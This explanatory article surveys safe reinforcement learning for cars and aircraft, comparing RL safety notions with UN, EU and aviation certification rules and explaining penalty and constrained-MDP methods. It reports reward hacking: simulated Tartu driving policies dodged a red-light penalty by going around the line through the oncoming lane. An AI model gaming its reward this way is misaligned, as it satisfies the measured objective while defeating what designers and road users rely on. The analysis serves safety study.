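# Safety requirements for reinforcement learning in driving and flight, and the safety notions that standard algorithms offer

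## How reinforcement learning works and what "safe" can mean in it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many repetitions shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. Engineers have used it to train controllers for cars, drones and helicopters, mostly in simulation. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that deals with harm, such as crashes, broken limits, and injury to people or damage to the machine. Researchers have proposed many definitions of "safe", which differ a lot in what they permit. A controller can satisfy one of them and still crash more often than any regulator of cars or aircraft would accept.

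### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and is now usually a neural network. It may involve chance, in which case π(a|s) denotes the probability of action a in state s.

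For example, in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies on a map of 436 km of lanes in Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually want to run the policies on a real car. They used self-play, meaning that the same policy drives all the moving vehicles in the simulated traffic. At each 0.1-second step, the policy receives a list of numbers describing the car's own speed and size, the positions and speeds of the nearest 63 objects, the nearest 200 pieces of lane and road edge, the colour of the traffic lights, and the next two waypoints on the route. It then picks one of 13 steering angles and one of seven accelerations.

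The reward adds up separate terms. The driver gains 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint and a little for keeping to the lane centre, and loses points for harsh acceleration, running red lights and collisions. The deduction for hitting another vehicle is C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a weight between 0 and 1. The researchers draw a new C for each simulated driver so that the traffic contains both careful and careless ones. With C at its maximum, a collision at 10 m/s loses 2 points, as much as the driver gains from eight waypoints. If C is 0.5 or more, a collision also ends the drive, so the driver can earn no further reward. The reward therefore discourages collisions but does not forbid them, and points gained elsewhere can offset the deduction.

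The reward also does not always match what its designers intended, and researchers call it reward hacking when a policy exploits the mismatch. In this simulator, the line that marks a red light spans only the lane entering the junction. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their policies, and in about 16% of them the car had avoided the penalty by driving around the end of the line in the oncoming lane.

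### Return, discounting and the Markov decision process

The agent's task is to collect a large return, the sum of rewards over a run, and most algorithms give later rewards less weight:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The driving policy in *TerraTransfer* (2026) uses 0.99. With that value, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and one 600 steps away for about 0.2%. At ten steps per second, those rewards are ten seconds and one minute away.

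Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run has no fixed end, but it also makes a crash one minute ahead barely affect the present choice. The crash gains weight as it comes closer, which is good enough if the car can still brake by then. Discounting works less well for mistakes that are hard to correct later, such as taking off without enough fuel.

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Real vehicles meet this assumption only roughly. In the Tartu simulator, each vehicle has its own tyre friction, which the policy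 cannot observe, so two corners that look identical to the policy can end differently.

Ordinary RL looks for the policy with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[G], where E is an average over starting situations, the policy's own random choices and chance in the environment. Most of the disagreement about safety in RL comes from the use of this average. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call expected return the risk-neutral criterion because it ignores the variance of the return and everything else about its distribution except the mean.

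### Training and deployment

During training, the program runs the current policy many times, compares how well things went after each action with what it had predicted, and adjusts the network so that actions that did better than predicted become more likely. This takes a lot of experience. Sisask and colleagues trained one of their two networks on 630 years' worth of driving, which took eight to ten days on a single graphics processor.

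Reinforcement learning also requires mistakes, because the learner has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. García and Fernández point out that random exploration may constantly crash a helicopter that is learning to hover. Without outside knowledge, the program has to enter a bad state before it can learn that the state is bad. This is why simulators are used, since nobody could safely collect 630 years of a beginner's driving on real roads.

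Deployment comes after training, when the policy controls a real vehicle. Everything the policy has learned comes from a simulator, which may match the real world poorly. Sisask and colleagues saw a similar problem between two simulators when they moved their policies from the training simulator to CARLA, a more detailed one. On a standard set of CARLA routes, the policies scored about 30 out of 100, against 93 for Gigaflow, the earlier system whose results the researchers were trying to reproduce. They estimated that some 84% of the red-light violations they inspected came from a mismatch in the rules. The training simulator penalised a car for touching a red line, while CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not yet fully inside the junction when the light changes. The policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the researchers began to vary the steering and accelerator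 response at random during training.

Driving policies can perform very well in simulation. Gigaflow's developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. However, *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) reports that deployment of simulation-trained driving policies on real vehicles remains limited, and that a policy that does well in simulation can still fail when transferred directly to a real vehicle.

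### Four questions that separate the notions of safety

"Safe" has several meanings in this literature. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) lists four: consistent performance across conditions, respect for constraints, an objective that matches what people really want, and a working mechanism for human intervention. The car that drives round the red line fails the third. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives five definitions, among them never reaching a state that humans have labelled unsafe and always being able to return to an earlier state.

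The definition that García and Fernández gave in 2015 is still the usual starting point. For them, safe RL means learning policies with the highest expected return for tasks where the system also has to perform tolerably well, or keep within safety limits, or both, and this may apply while it learns, once it is in use, or throughout. With so many alternatives in it, the definition fits nearly everything. Four questions pin a claim of safety down much further:

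1. Does harm count as a total over the run, or at each step?
2. Does the limit apply to the mean over many runs, to the bad tail, or to every run?
3. Does it hold only in the training model, or also when the world differs from that model?
4. Does it apply during learning, after learning, or both?

Some safety requirements limit a total, while others must hold at every moment. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car, which must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. How it spreads that use over the trip does not matter. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists requirements that must hold at every moment, such as the minimum distance between a car and its surroundings, and the altitude corridor of a drone, where dropping below the floor can mean hitting the ground.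 A limit on the total would still allow the drone to drop below the floor now and then, provided it did so only briefly.

Recent papers almost all agree that a limit on expected cost is a weak safety requirement. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) notes that a policy can have a small expected cost and still a non-negligible probability of unsafe runs. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such limits insufficient for collision avoidance, where one violation can be catastrophic. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites the same weakness as a reason to add protection at each step during operation. However, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates that, with a suitable cost signal, a limit on expected cost implies a limit on the probability of violation, even though the two kinds of limit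 are not equivalent.

Claims of safety "with high probability" need careful reading for the same reason. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy the algorithm selects has an expected cost below the limit. This does not make any particular run very likely to stay below the limit, and the paper states that its constraint gives no guarantee for each run.

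A safety constraint can apply at every step and still let the cost exceed the limit in some runs, because it may restrict only the expected cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a constraint. One limits the expected cost at each step, while another limits the total cost over a run but must hold with probability one.

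García and Fernández distinguish two sources of uncertainty. One is chance within a world that the model describes correctly, such as a gust of wind of a kind the model includes. The other is error in the model itself. For example, the simulated cars in Tartu have friction coefficients between 0.7 and 1.3, roughly the range of dry asphalt and better. Tartu's winters bring ice, which has a coefficient nearer 0.1, so results from the simulation don't show how those policies would behave on icy roads. Robust RL, as Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez define it, tries to cope with this second kind of uncertainty. It typically fixes a set of possible models and maximises return under the worst of them, so any guarantee covers only the models in that set.

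A safety requirement can apply during learning or only after it. The definition in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* covers the learning phase: every policy that the algorithm executes while learning must meet the limit. According to *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, methods for safety after training often need little prior knowledge, while methods for safety during training typically need strong assumptions, for instance that engineers already know the dynamics or have a safe controller. If a policy for a car or aircraft learns entirely in simulation, a crash in training hurts nobody, so only safety after learning matters. Safety during learning matters too once a developer lets the policy keep learning in the real vehicle.

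### How published taxonomies divide the field

Later surveys build on García and Fernández's classification, which divides safe reinforcement learning methods into two groups. The first group changes what the algorithm optimises. The second keeps the objective and changes how the agent explores, using either outside knowledge (demonstrations or a teacher's advice) or a measure of risk that steers the agent away from dangerous actions.

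The branch on objectives has four groups. Constrained criteria maximise the return subject to limits on other quantities. Worst-case criteria rank policies by their worst outcome. Risk-sensitive criteria trade return against a measure of risk, such as the variance or the probability of ending in an error state. The fourth group covers the remaining criteria, which are measures from finance such as value at risk.

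García and Fernández repeat a small example by Heger from 1994 to show how much the choice of criterion can matter. Leaving aside a small term common to both, one policy has an average return of 311 and a worst case of 44, while the other has an average and a worst case of 310. A risk-neutral algorithm picks the first policy, which gains 1 on average but risks a return 266 lower. A worst-case algorithm picks the second. But García and Fernández consider worst-case criteria too restrictive in general, because such criteria give full weight to severe events that may never occur.

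Of the four questions, the 2015 scheme covers mean versus worst case well, has a subdivision for model error, and deals with safety during learning mainly in its branch on exploration. It has no separate category for the difference between totals and steps. Research is also spread unevenly across the scheme. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a mapping of the literature, found that constrained criteria were the most common approach, with 18 studies, and found no studies with a worst-case criterion. That absence may be partly because such work is often called robust RL or robust control.

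In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) divides the field differently, warning against treating safety as a single concept and listing seven notions of it. The right-hand column below relates each notion to the four questions.

| Notion in Bista's list | What it requires | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost safety | Average cost over time stays below a budget | Total, mean |
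| Chance constraint | Violations have a small probability | Tail |
| State-wise invariance | The state never leaves a safe set | Each step, every run |
| Training-time safety | No unsafe exploration during learning | During learning |
| Deployment safety | The final policy is safe | After learning |
| Robust safety | Safety survives model error and disturbances | World differs from model |
| Multi-agent safety | Constraints link several agents | None of the four |

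A policy can satisfy more than one of these seven notions, because most rows specify only part of what "safe" means. For example, it can have expected-cost safety and deployment safety but lack robust safety. An engineer who reads only "safe after training" can't tell whether the claim concerns an average or every trip.

### Two policies with the same average

A simple invented case will help to compare the notions. Policy A causes a scrape on one trip in 100, and a scrape counts as harm 1. Policy B never scrapes anything, but on one trip in a million it causes a fatal crash, which counts as harm 10,000. The average harm per trip is

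A: 1/100 × 1 = 0.01

B: 1/1,000,000 × 10,000 = 0.01

Over a million trips, A can be expected to cause about 10,000 scrapes and B about one fatal crash. The example counts a death as 10,000 times as bad as a scrape so that the two policies have the same average harm. Someone who thinks a death is far worse than that can give it more weight, and A then has the lower average. With the original weight, average harm gives no reason to prefer either policy, but other notions of safety will rank them differently.

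## What regulators require before a car or aircraft may operate

Regulators would not treat policies A and B as equivalent. The rules for cars and aircraft deal with severe events separately from mild ones, so a manufacturer can't offset a fatal crash by avoiding scrapes elsewhere. Regulators use a decades-old numerical scale for large aircraft. But the rules for automated driving that a UN body adopted in 2026 set no maximum accident rate and require the manufacturer to argue, with evidence, that its system is safe enough.

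### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. It adopted two texts, one for each of two treaties (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale and accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China. It is a common standard that each country still has to turn into national law.

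Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July, and they have six months to object. If more than a fifth object, the regulation fails. Otherwise, it takes effect around the end of January 2027. Countries under the 1998 agreement are at an earlier stage. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, asked the public in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) whether the draft conflicted with existing US standards. Transport Canada asked in *United Nations Global Technical Regulation Automated Driving Systems* whether Canadian driving conditions pose risks that the draft doesn't cover.

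Both texts apply to systems that perform the whole "dynamic driving task", meaning all the real-time work of operating the vehicle, within an operating domain that the manufacturer declares. They cover systems that may hand control back to a person at short notice (Level 3 on the scale of the engineering body SAE) and systems that need no human supervision (Levels 4 and 5). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they exclude simpler driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control.

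### As safe as a competent and careful driver

The draft global regulation's central principle is that an automated driving system must be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems*.

The second half sets a higher bar than the average driver, since accident statistics include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is also vague. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept and leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies it, with allowance for national differences. The guidance mentions approaches based on a reference driver and approaches based on behaviour, and gives neither priority.

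UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule that covers automated lane keeping on motorways, includes a reference model of a competent driver for judging whether a collision was preventable. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes at no more than 0.774 g. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres before braking begins. If the model driver would also have hit the other car, the collision doesn't count as preventable.

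A behaviour-based approach describes careful driving directly, for example by the distance a car keeps or the signals it obeys. It can lead to a different judgement of a learned policy than accident statistics would. The simulated cars in Tartu that avoided the red-light penalty by using the oncoming lane would not worsen accident statistics until one of them hit something, but they would fail a behaviour-based test immediately because no careful driver does that.

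"Unreasonable risk" also needs interpretation. In May 2026, SAE proposed guidance on when a problem found in service counts as one. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), this would depend on how often the problem occurs and how severe it is within the declared operating domain. On this reading, some imperfect driving can be acceptable, such as occasionally braking harder than necessary. A rare but predictable failure to see a pedestrian may not be acceptable.

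The UN rules don't set an acceptable frequency of harm. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft has no single, bright-line performance metric. The EU's existing rules for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, also require freedom from unreasonable risk over the system's whole lifetime. Their annexes give 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, though a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. At an average speed of 50 km/h, that is one death in 500 million km. Gigaflow's 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents aren't directly comparable, because most incidents kill nobody, but the gap suggests that even a good simulation record is little evidence of how often fatal crashes would occur.

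### What the manufacturer has to submit

The main document is an assurance case, which the UN rules call a safety case. It consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be that the car yields to pedestrians at crossings throughout its operating domain. The argument explains why certain tests and analyses would support that claim, and the evidence is their results. Under Regulation No. 185, the approval authority reviews the case.

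The reliability of an assurance case depends on the organisation that wrote it, so the manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a set of audited and documented processes for finding and controlling risks from design to the end of the vehicle's life. According to Sandhu and colleagues, the duties extend through the supply chain to software developers and service providers. If a developer trains a driving policy in a simulator that another company built, the manufacturer would presumably be responsible for both the policy and the simulator.

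Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on management systems, assurance cases and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This approach suits a technology that varies a lot between manufacturers, and developers would be tempted to train on a fixed list of test scenarios. But the approach moves much of the burden to reviewers, who have to notice what an assurance case leaves out.

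GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the global regulation, which requires evidence from tests in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads. The manufacturer must also show that its simulation is credible, meaning that the results match reality closely enough for the claim they support. This requirement matters greatly for reinforcement learning, which gets nearly all its experience in simulation. The Tartu simulator could support a claim about dry roads but not one about ice, no matter how many years of simulated driving the researchers added.

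Credibility also depends on what a simulator is for. A rough simulator may be good enough for training if the developer then tests the policy in a more realistic setting. But if the developer uses the same simulator to train the policy and to produce the safety evidence, a policy that has learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator will also score well in the test.

### Fallback and monitoring in service

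The system must also bring the vehicle to what the UN documents call a mitigated risk condition when it can no longer drive normally, for instance because a sensor has failed or the car is about to leave its operating domain. Under proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, this is expected to be a full stop with the parking brake on. The car may stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway first, or drive to the nearest parking spot. The rules specify when the system must do this, but not how.

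That freedom is sensible because the best place to stop depends on the traffic and on what has broken. But the fallback then needs its own evidence, since a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway at night meets the requirement to stop but creates a new danger. A policy that learned only from normal driving may have little experience of such situations. The draft guidance therefore covers normal situations, critical situations and failures separately, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*.

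Manufacturers must keep collecting evidence after release, and each vehicle carries a data recorder. Sandhu and colleagues list the events a manufacturer has to report, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres and any operation outside the operating domain. The manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where the rules require it, and submit safety data every year. It must also be able to disable the driving system remotely.

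Regulators who require monitoring in service implicitly accept that evidence from before release will be incomplete. Monitoring lets them catch a moderately common problem early in a small fleet. It helps much less with very rare events, because people have been hurt by the time a pattern appears in the data.

The framework also assumes that the software does not learn in the vehicle in a way that changes how it drives. A developer may still train a policy by reinforcement learning, freeze it, and submit the frozen version. The rules exclude a car that keeps adjusting its policy on the road, because the assurance case would no longer describe the software in use. Similar reasoning applies to updates. In 2022, the car makers' association OICA backed the UN working party's view that a new version of AI software needs approval if it affects something the authority has approved (GlobalAutoRegs,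 *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

### Broken parts and bad decisions

Car engineers already had standards for the two main ways a vehicle's electronics can cause harm. ISO 26262 covers failures, such as a seized steering motor or a flipped bit in a memory chip. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation.

Under ISO 26262, engineers list hazards and rate each one on how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver could keep control. Together, the ratings give an integrity level from A to D, and higher levels require stricter development and testing. At level D, the standard's usual target for random hardware faults is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. A driverless car has no driver to keep control, so the third rating can no longer lower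 the level.

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has failed, so a failure rate cannot measure them. The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers address known hazardous situations by improving the design or shrinking the operating domain. Unknown hazardous situations are harder to address, and much of the testing is done to find them. The manufacturer has to argue that few enough of them remain.

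Most of the ways a learned policy can fail fall under ISO 21448. When the Tartu cars drove round the red-light line, the network was computing its output correctly from its weights, so a second processor would have produced the same manoeuvre. ISO 26262 still applies to the computer that runs the network, but a developer could meet it in full with a policy that drives badly. A newer specification from ISO (2025), ISO/TS 5083, covers automated driving as a whole and describes how to build an assurance case for it.

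### The severity scale for transport aircraft

Aviation regulators have set numerical limits on acceptable risk for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both certify large passenger aircraft under rule 25.1309. The FAA revised its version in 2024, bringing it closer to EASA's. The rule covers failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft and the people in it, such as "loss of all pitch control", whatever combination of faults causes them. The applicant rates each condition by severity, and the rating determines how rare the condition must be. The last column of the table gives the software level for each severity.

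| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or a little more work for the crew | No binding figure | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, discomfort for the crew, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overloaded crew, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
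| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation that the regulators' guidance sets out. Historically, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so all catastrophic system failures together get a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The guidance then assumes, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divides the budget equally:

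10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

The number therefore depends on the accident record and complexity of large aircraft. For the simplest small piston aircraft, FAA guidance has accepted a probability of 10⁻⁶ for a catastrophic failure condition, a thousand times the limit for large aircraft.

This probability is also an average, the expected number of times a failure condition occurs over the life of the whole fleet divided by the fleet's flight hours. It doesn't guarantee that a catastrophe will never happen. Unlike a budget on average harm, though, aviation rules set a separate limit for each severe condition, and good performance elsewhere can't raise it. If policies A and B flew aircraft on one-hour trips, and B's crash killed several people, B's rate of one crash per million trips would be a thousand times too high, however few scrapes it had.

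A second requirement is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the applicant believes that failure to be. This protects against errors in the applicant's probability estimates, and it is why critical aircraft systems have backups that do not share a power supply or a sensor. Aircraft need such backups more than cars do, because an aircraft can't stop at the side of the road after a failure and has to keep flying until it lands.

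### Why software has no failure rate

The probabilities in the table work well for hardware, because engineers can measure how often valves and circuit boards wear out or break and combine those rates to estimate how often several will fail together. Software doesn't wear out, but an error in it is present in every copy from the day of release and causes a failure whenever a certain input arrives. Running the same program on three computers doesn't protect against such errors, since all three fail at the same moment.

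In 1988 guidance, the FAA justified leaving software out of the calculation on the grounds that nobody can feasibly estimate how many errors remain after development and testing. Testing could in principle measure a failure rate directly, but measuring a rate of 10⁻⁹ would take far more hours than any programme can fly.

Regulators therefore judge software by how carefully its developers worked, an approach known as development assurance. The usual standard is DO-178C, published by the industry body RTCA. Software is level A if an error in it could contribute to a catastrophic condition. Its developer must then meet 71 objectives, and someone independent must check 30 of them. Level D software has to meet only 26 objectives. The objectives include written requirements, reviews, and links from every requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. At level A, tests must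 also show that each condition in every decision in the code can change that decision's outcome on its own.

Meeting all 71 objectives is supposed to leave few errors in the software, and the evidence that it does is mostly the good record of aircraft that fly with such software. Nobody claims that meeting them ensures the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

Neural networks fit this scheme badly. The code that runs a network is a short series of multiplications and additions, and a handful of tests may exercise every line. The behaviour comes from the weights, which can number in the millions, and no engineer can point to the ones that implement "stay above the floor of the altitude corridor". So a developer could meet the objectives for the code and learn almost nothing about how the aircraft will fly. The car and aircraft sectors both have numerical targets for hardware failures,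 but neither has an accepted way to quantify the risk of bad decisions by a network that works as built.

### Where reinforcement learning stands in aviation

EASA has worked on this gap since before 2021, when it published the first version of a concept paper on machine learning. Issue 02 of that paper, from March 2024, proposes "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to training. The applicant must define the operating domain, show that the data cover it completely and in the right proportions, and keep test data separate from training data. The applicant must then show that the trained model performs about as well on new inputs as on its training data, and that small changes to an input don't cause large changes in the output.

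In November 2025, EASA turned much of this work into a formal proposal for detailed specifications and guidance on trustworthy AI. The proposal covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in unlabelled data. It does not cover reinforcement learning, which EASA took up in June 2026 in the proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. Concept papers are not binding, but EASA has used earlier issues to prepare its formal proposals, so reinforcement learning seems to be roughly one step behind the other two methods.

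Reinforcement learning probably comes last because the objectives in Issue 02 largely concern a dataset that an assessor can inspect before training starts. A reinforcement learning agent has no such dataset. It produces its own data by acting in a simulator, and the data change as the policy changes. For example, a policy that learns early to avoid strong crosswinds will collect little experience of them. An assessor would have to examine the simulator, which situations the agent met in it, and how often.

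The reward function needs the same scrutiny. In supervised learning, an assessor can check a sample of labels for errors. But checking a reward function line by line can miss opportunities for reward hacking, where the system earns high reward without doing what its designers intended.

The FAA has moved more cautiously. Its 2024 roadmap on AI safety separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in operation, and treats the second kind as a different assurance problem. For now, the realistic candidate for approval in driving or flight is a policy trained in simulation and then frozen.

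### What both sectors demand

The rules for cars and aircraft differ in form, and people have far less experience applying the ones for cars. But they share six requirements, against which the safety notions used in reinforcement learning can be compared.

1. Limits on single events. Severe harm has a limit of its own, and good performance elsewhere can't raise it. Aviation does this for each failure condition. The driving rules do it less formally, through the severity of each risk.

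2. Very low rates. For a catastrophic failure condition in a large aircraft, the limit is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The UN driving rules give no figure, but a competent and careful driver rarely causes a fatal crash, and the EU's indicative criterion is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

3. Validity over an operating domain. The evidence has to cover all the conditions in which the system may operate, including unusual ones. A good average over typical trips is not enough if the system fails in heavy rain and the domain includes heavy rain.

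4. A safe response to failure. A car has to reach a stop that lowers the risk. An aircraft has to survive any single failure and still be able to land.

5. Evidence before public exposure. The manufacturer has to make its case before the system goes into service. Aviation authorities and the members of the 1958 agreement review that case first. In the United States and Canada, car makers certify their own vehicles, so an authority may see the evidence only later.

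6. Renewed evidence after changes. An approval applies to a particular version in a particular domain. If a developer retrains the network, even with the same code and the same reward, the result is a new policy, and the developer has to show which of the old evidence still applies.

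## Safety on average: accident penalties and cost budgets

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not represent any of these six requirements separately. It treats an accident as a negative reward, and how strongly training discourages accidents depends on the size of that penalty. The most studied alternative measures harm separately from reward and keeps its average within a set budget. Both approaches control an average over many runs, and both have trouble with accidents as rare as the ones regulators care about.

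### An accident as a negative reward

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, worked out how large the penalty for an accident has to be for a car that learns to overtake. A run without an accident earns between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car gets past smoothly. A run with an accident earns −r. If an accident has probability p, accidents contribute −pr to the expected return.

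Suppose the accident penalty r is 1,000 and the accident probability p is one in a million per run. Accidents then lower the average return by 0.001, and a reckless policy can make up for that with one more overtaking manoeuvre in every thousand runs. The penalty matters as much as the rest of the reward only when pr is around 1, so r has to be around 1/p. For an accident probability of 10⁻⁹, the penalty has to be about a billion.

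Penalties in practice are far smaller. In the Tartu simulator, if a driver has one collision at 10 m/s per 1,000 drives, one extra waypoint every 125 drives cancels even the largest deduction. (This leaves out the reward that a driver loses when a collision ends the drive.)

A designer could simply set r to a billion, but learning then becomes extremely noisy. The training program can only estimate the expected return from a sample of runs, and the error of that estimate depends on the variance of the return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that

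Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

When r equals 1/p, the first term equals r and the second is less than 4, so the variance is at least about r. If p is 10⁻⁹, the standard deviation is about 32,000, while the difference between a good and a bad overtaking manoeuvre is at most 2. Nearly every batch of runs contains no accident, so the penalty has no effect on the update. When a batch does contain an accident, the penalty outweighs everything else in it.

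The usual way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline, a prediction of the return, from each run's actual return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this doesn't help much here, because the program has to estimate the baseline from the same noisy returns. They also point out that any method that learns from expected return needs about 1/p runs on average before the first accident occurs.

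Simulators have become much faster since 2016, which weakens the argument a little. The merging task in that paper lasts about 25 seconds, so a billion runs, enough to expect one accident at a probability of 10⁻⁹ per run, come to roughly 790 years of driving. The Tartu simulator could produce that in under two weeks, but one accident is not enough to learn from. Estimating the average return of a single policy to within about 0.1 would take around 10¹¹ runs, or roughly three years at the same pace, and training changes the policy thousands of times.

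Designers can partly avoid this problem by making dangerous situations more common in the simulator than on the road, which raises p during training, or by penalising near misses, which happen much more often than collisions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) uses closeness to other vehicles as the cost for this reason. But a near miss is only a proxy for harm, and learning to keep a distance is slightly different from learning not to crash. In the paper's motorway simulation, a filter on the policy's actions cut collisions sharply even though the minimum distance to other vehicles fell from 13.9 to 11.5.

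Discounting shrinks the penalty further. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the penalty for a crash 500 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.007. Making the penalty about 150 times larger would offset this, but it would also make the penalty for an immediate crash about 150 times too large.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that no numerical trick would solve the problem and put hard safety constraints in a planner outside the learned part. Most researchers in safe RL instead changed the learning problem.

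### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an ordinary MDP with one or more cost functions and a limit for each. At every step, the environment returns a reward and, separately, a cost, for example 1 if the car touches another vehicle and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost of a policy is

J_C(π) = E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …]

and the task is to find the policy with the highest expected return J(π) among those with J_C(π) ≤ d. The limit d is the cost budget. A designer who wants to restrict both collisions and harsh braking can define two costs with two budgets.

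The main advantage of a cost budget is that the designer doesn't have to decide in advance how many points to deduct for a collision. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows how sensitive the results can be to that choice. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged "ant" robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but was supposed to stay inside a narrower strip. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot incurred huge costs. With a coefficient of 5, it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. A value in between may work, but a designer would have to find it by trial and error for each new task.

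Linear programming can solve a CMDP exactly if the problem is small and its model is known. Driving and flight have too many states for that, so researchers use approximate methods. The two best known are the Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimization.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method turns the budget back into a penalty but lets the program adjust the penalty's size. It combines the two goals into one expression:

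L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the price, in reward points, of one unit of cost. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost.
2. Raise λ if the cost is above the budget and lower it if the cost is below, but never let it fall under zero: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)), where η is a small step size.
3. Change the policy so that reward minus λ times cost goes up.

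Suppose the budget is 25, η is 0.01, and the policy's average cost is 45. Each round adds 0.2 to λ, which reaches 1 after five rounds. If the cost then drops to 20, each round subtracts only 0.05, and λ takes 20 rounds to return to zero. For much of that time, the policy is more cautious than the budget requires. Then λ becomes too low, the cost rises again, and the cycle may repeat.

This lag is the method's best-known weakness. In experiments by Achiam and colleagues, a Lagrangian method kept the ant robot roughly within its budget until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. Cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. In simpler tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept cost within the budget but could greatly reduce the return.

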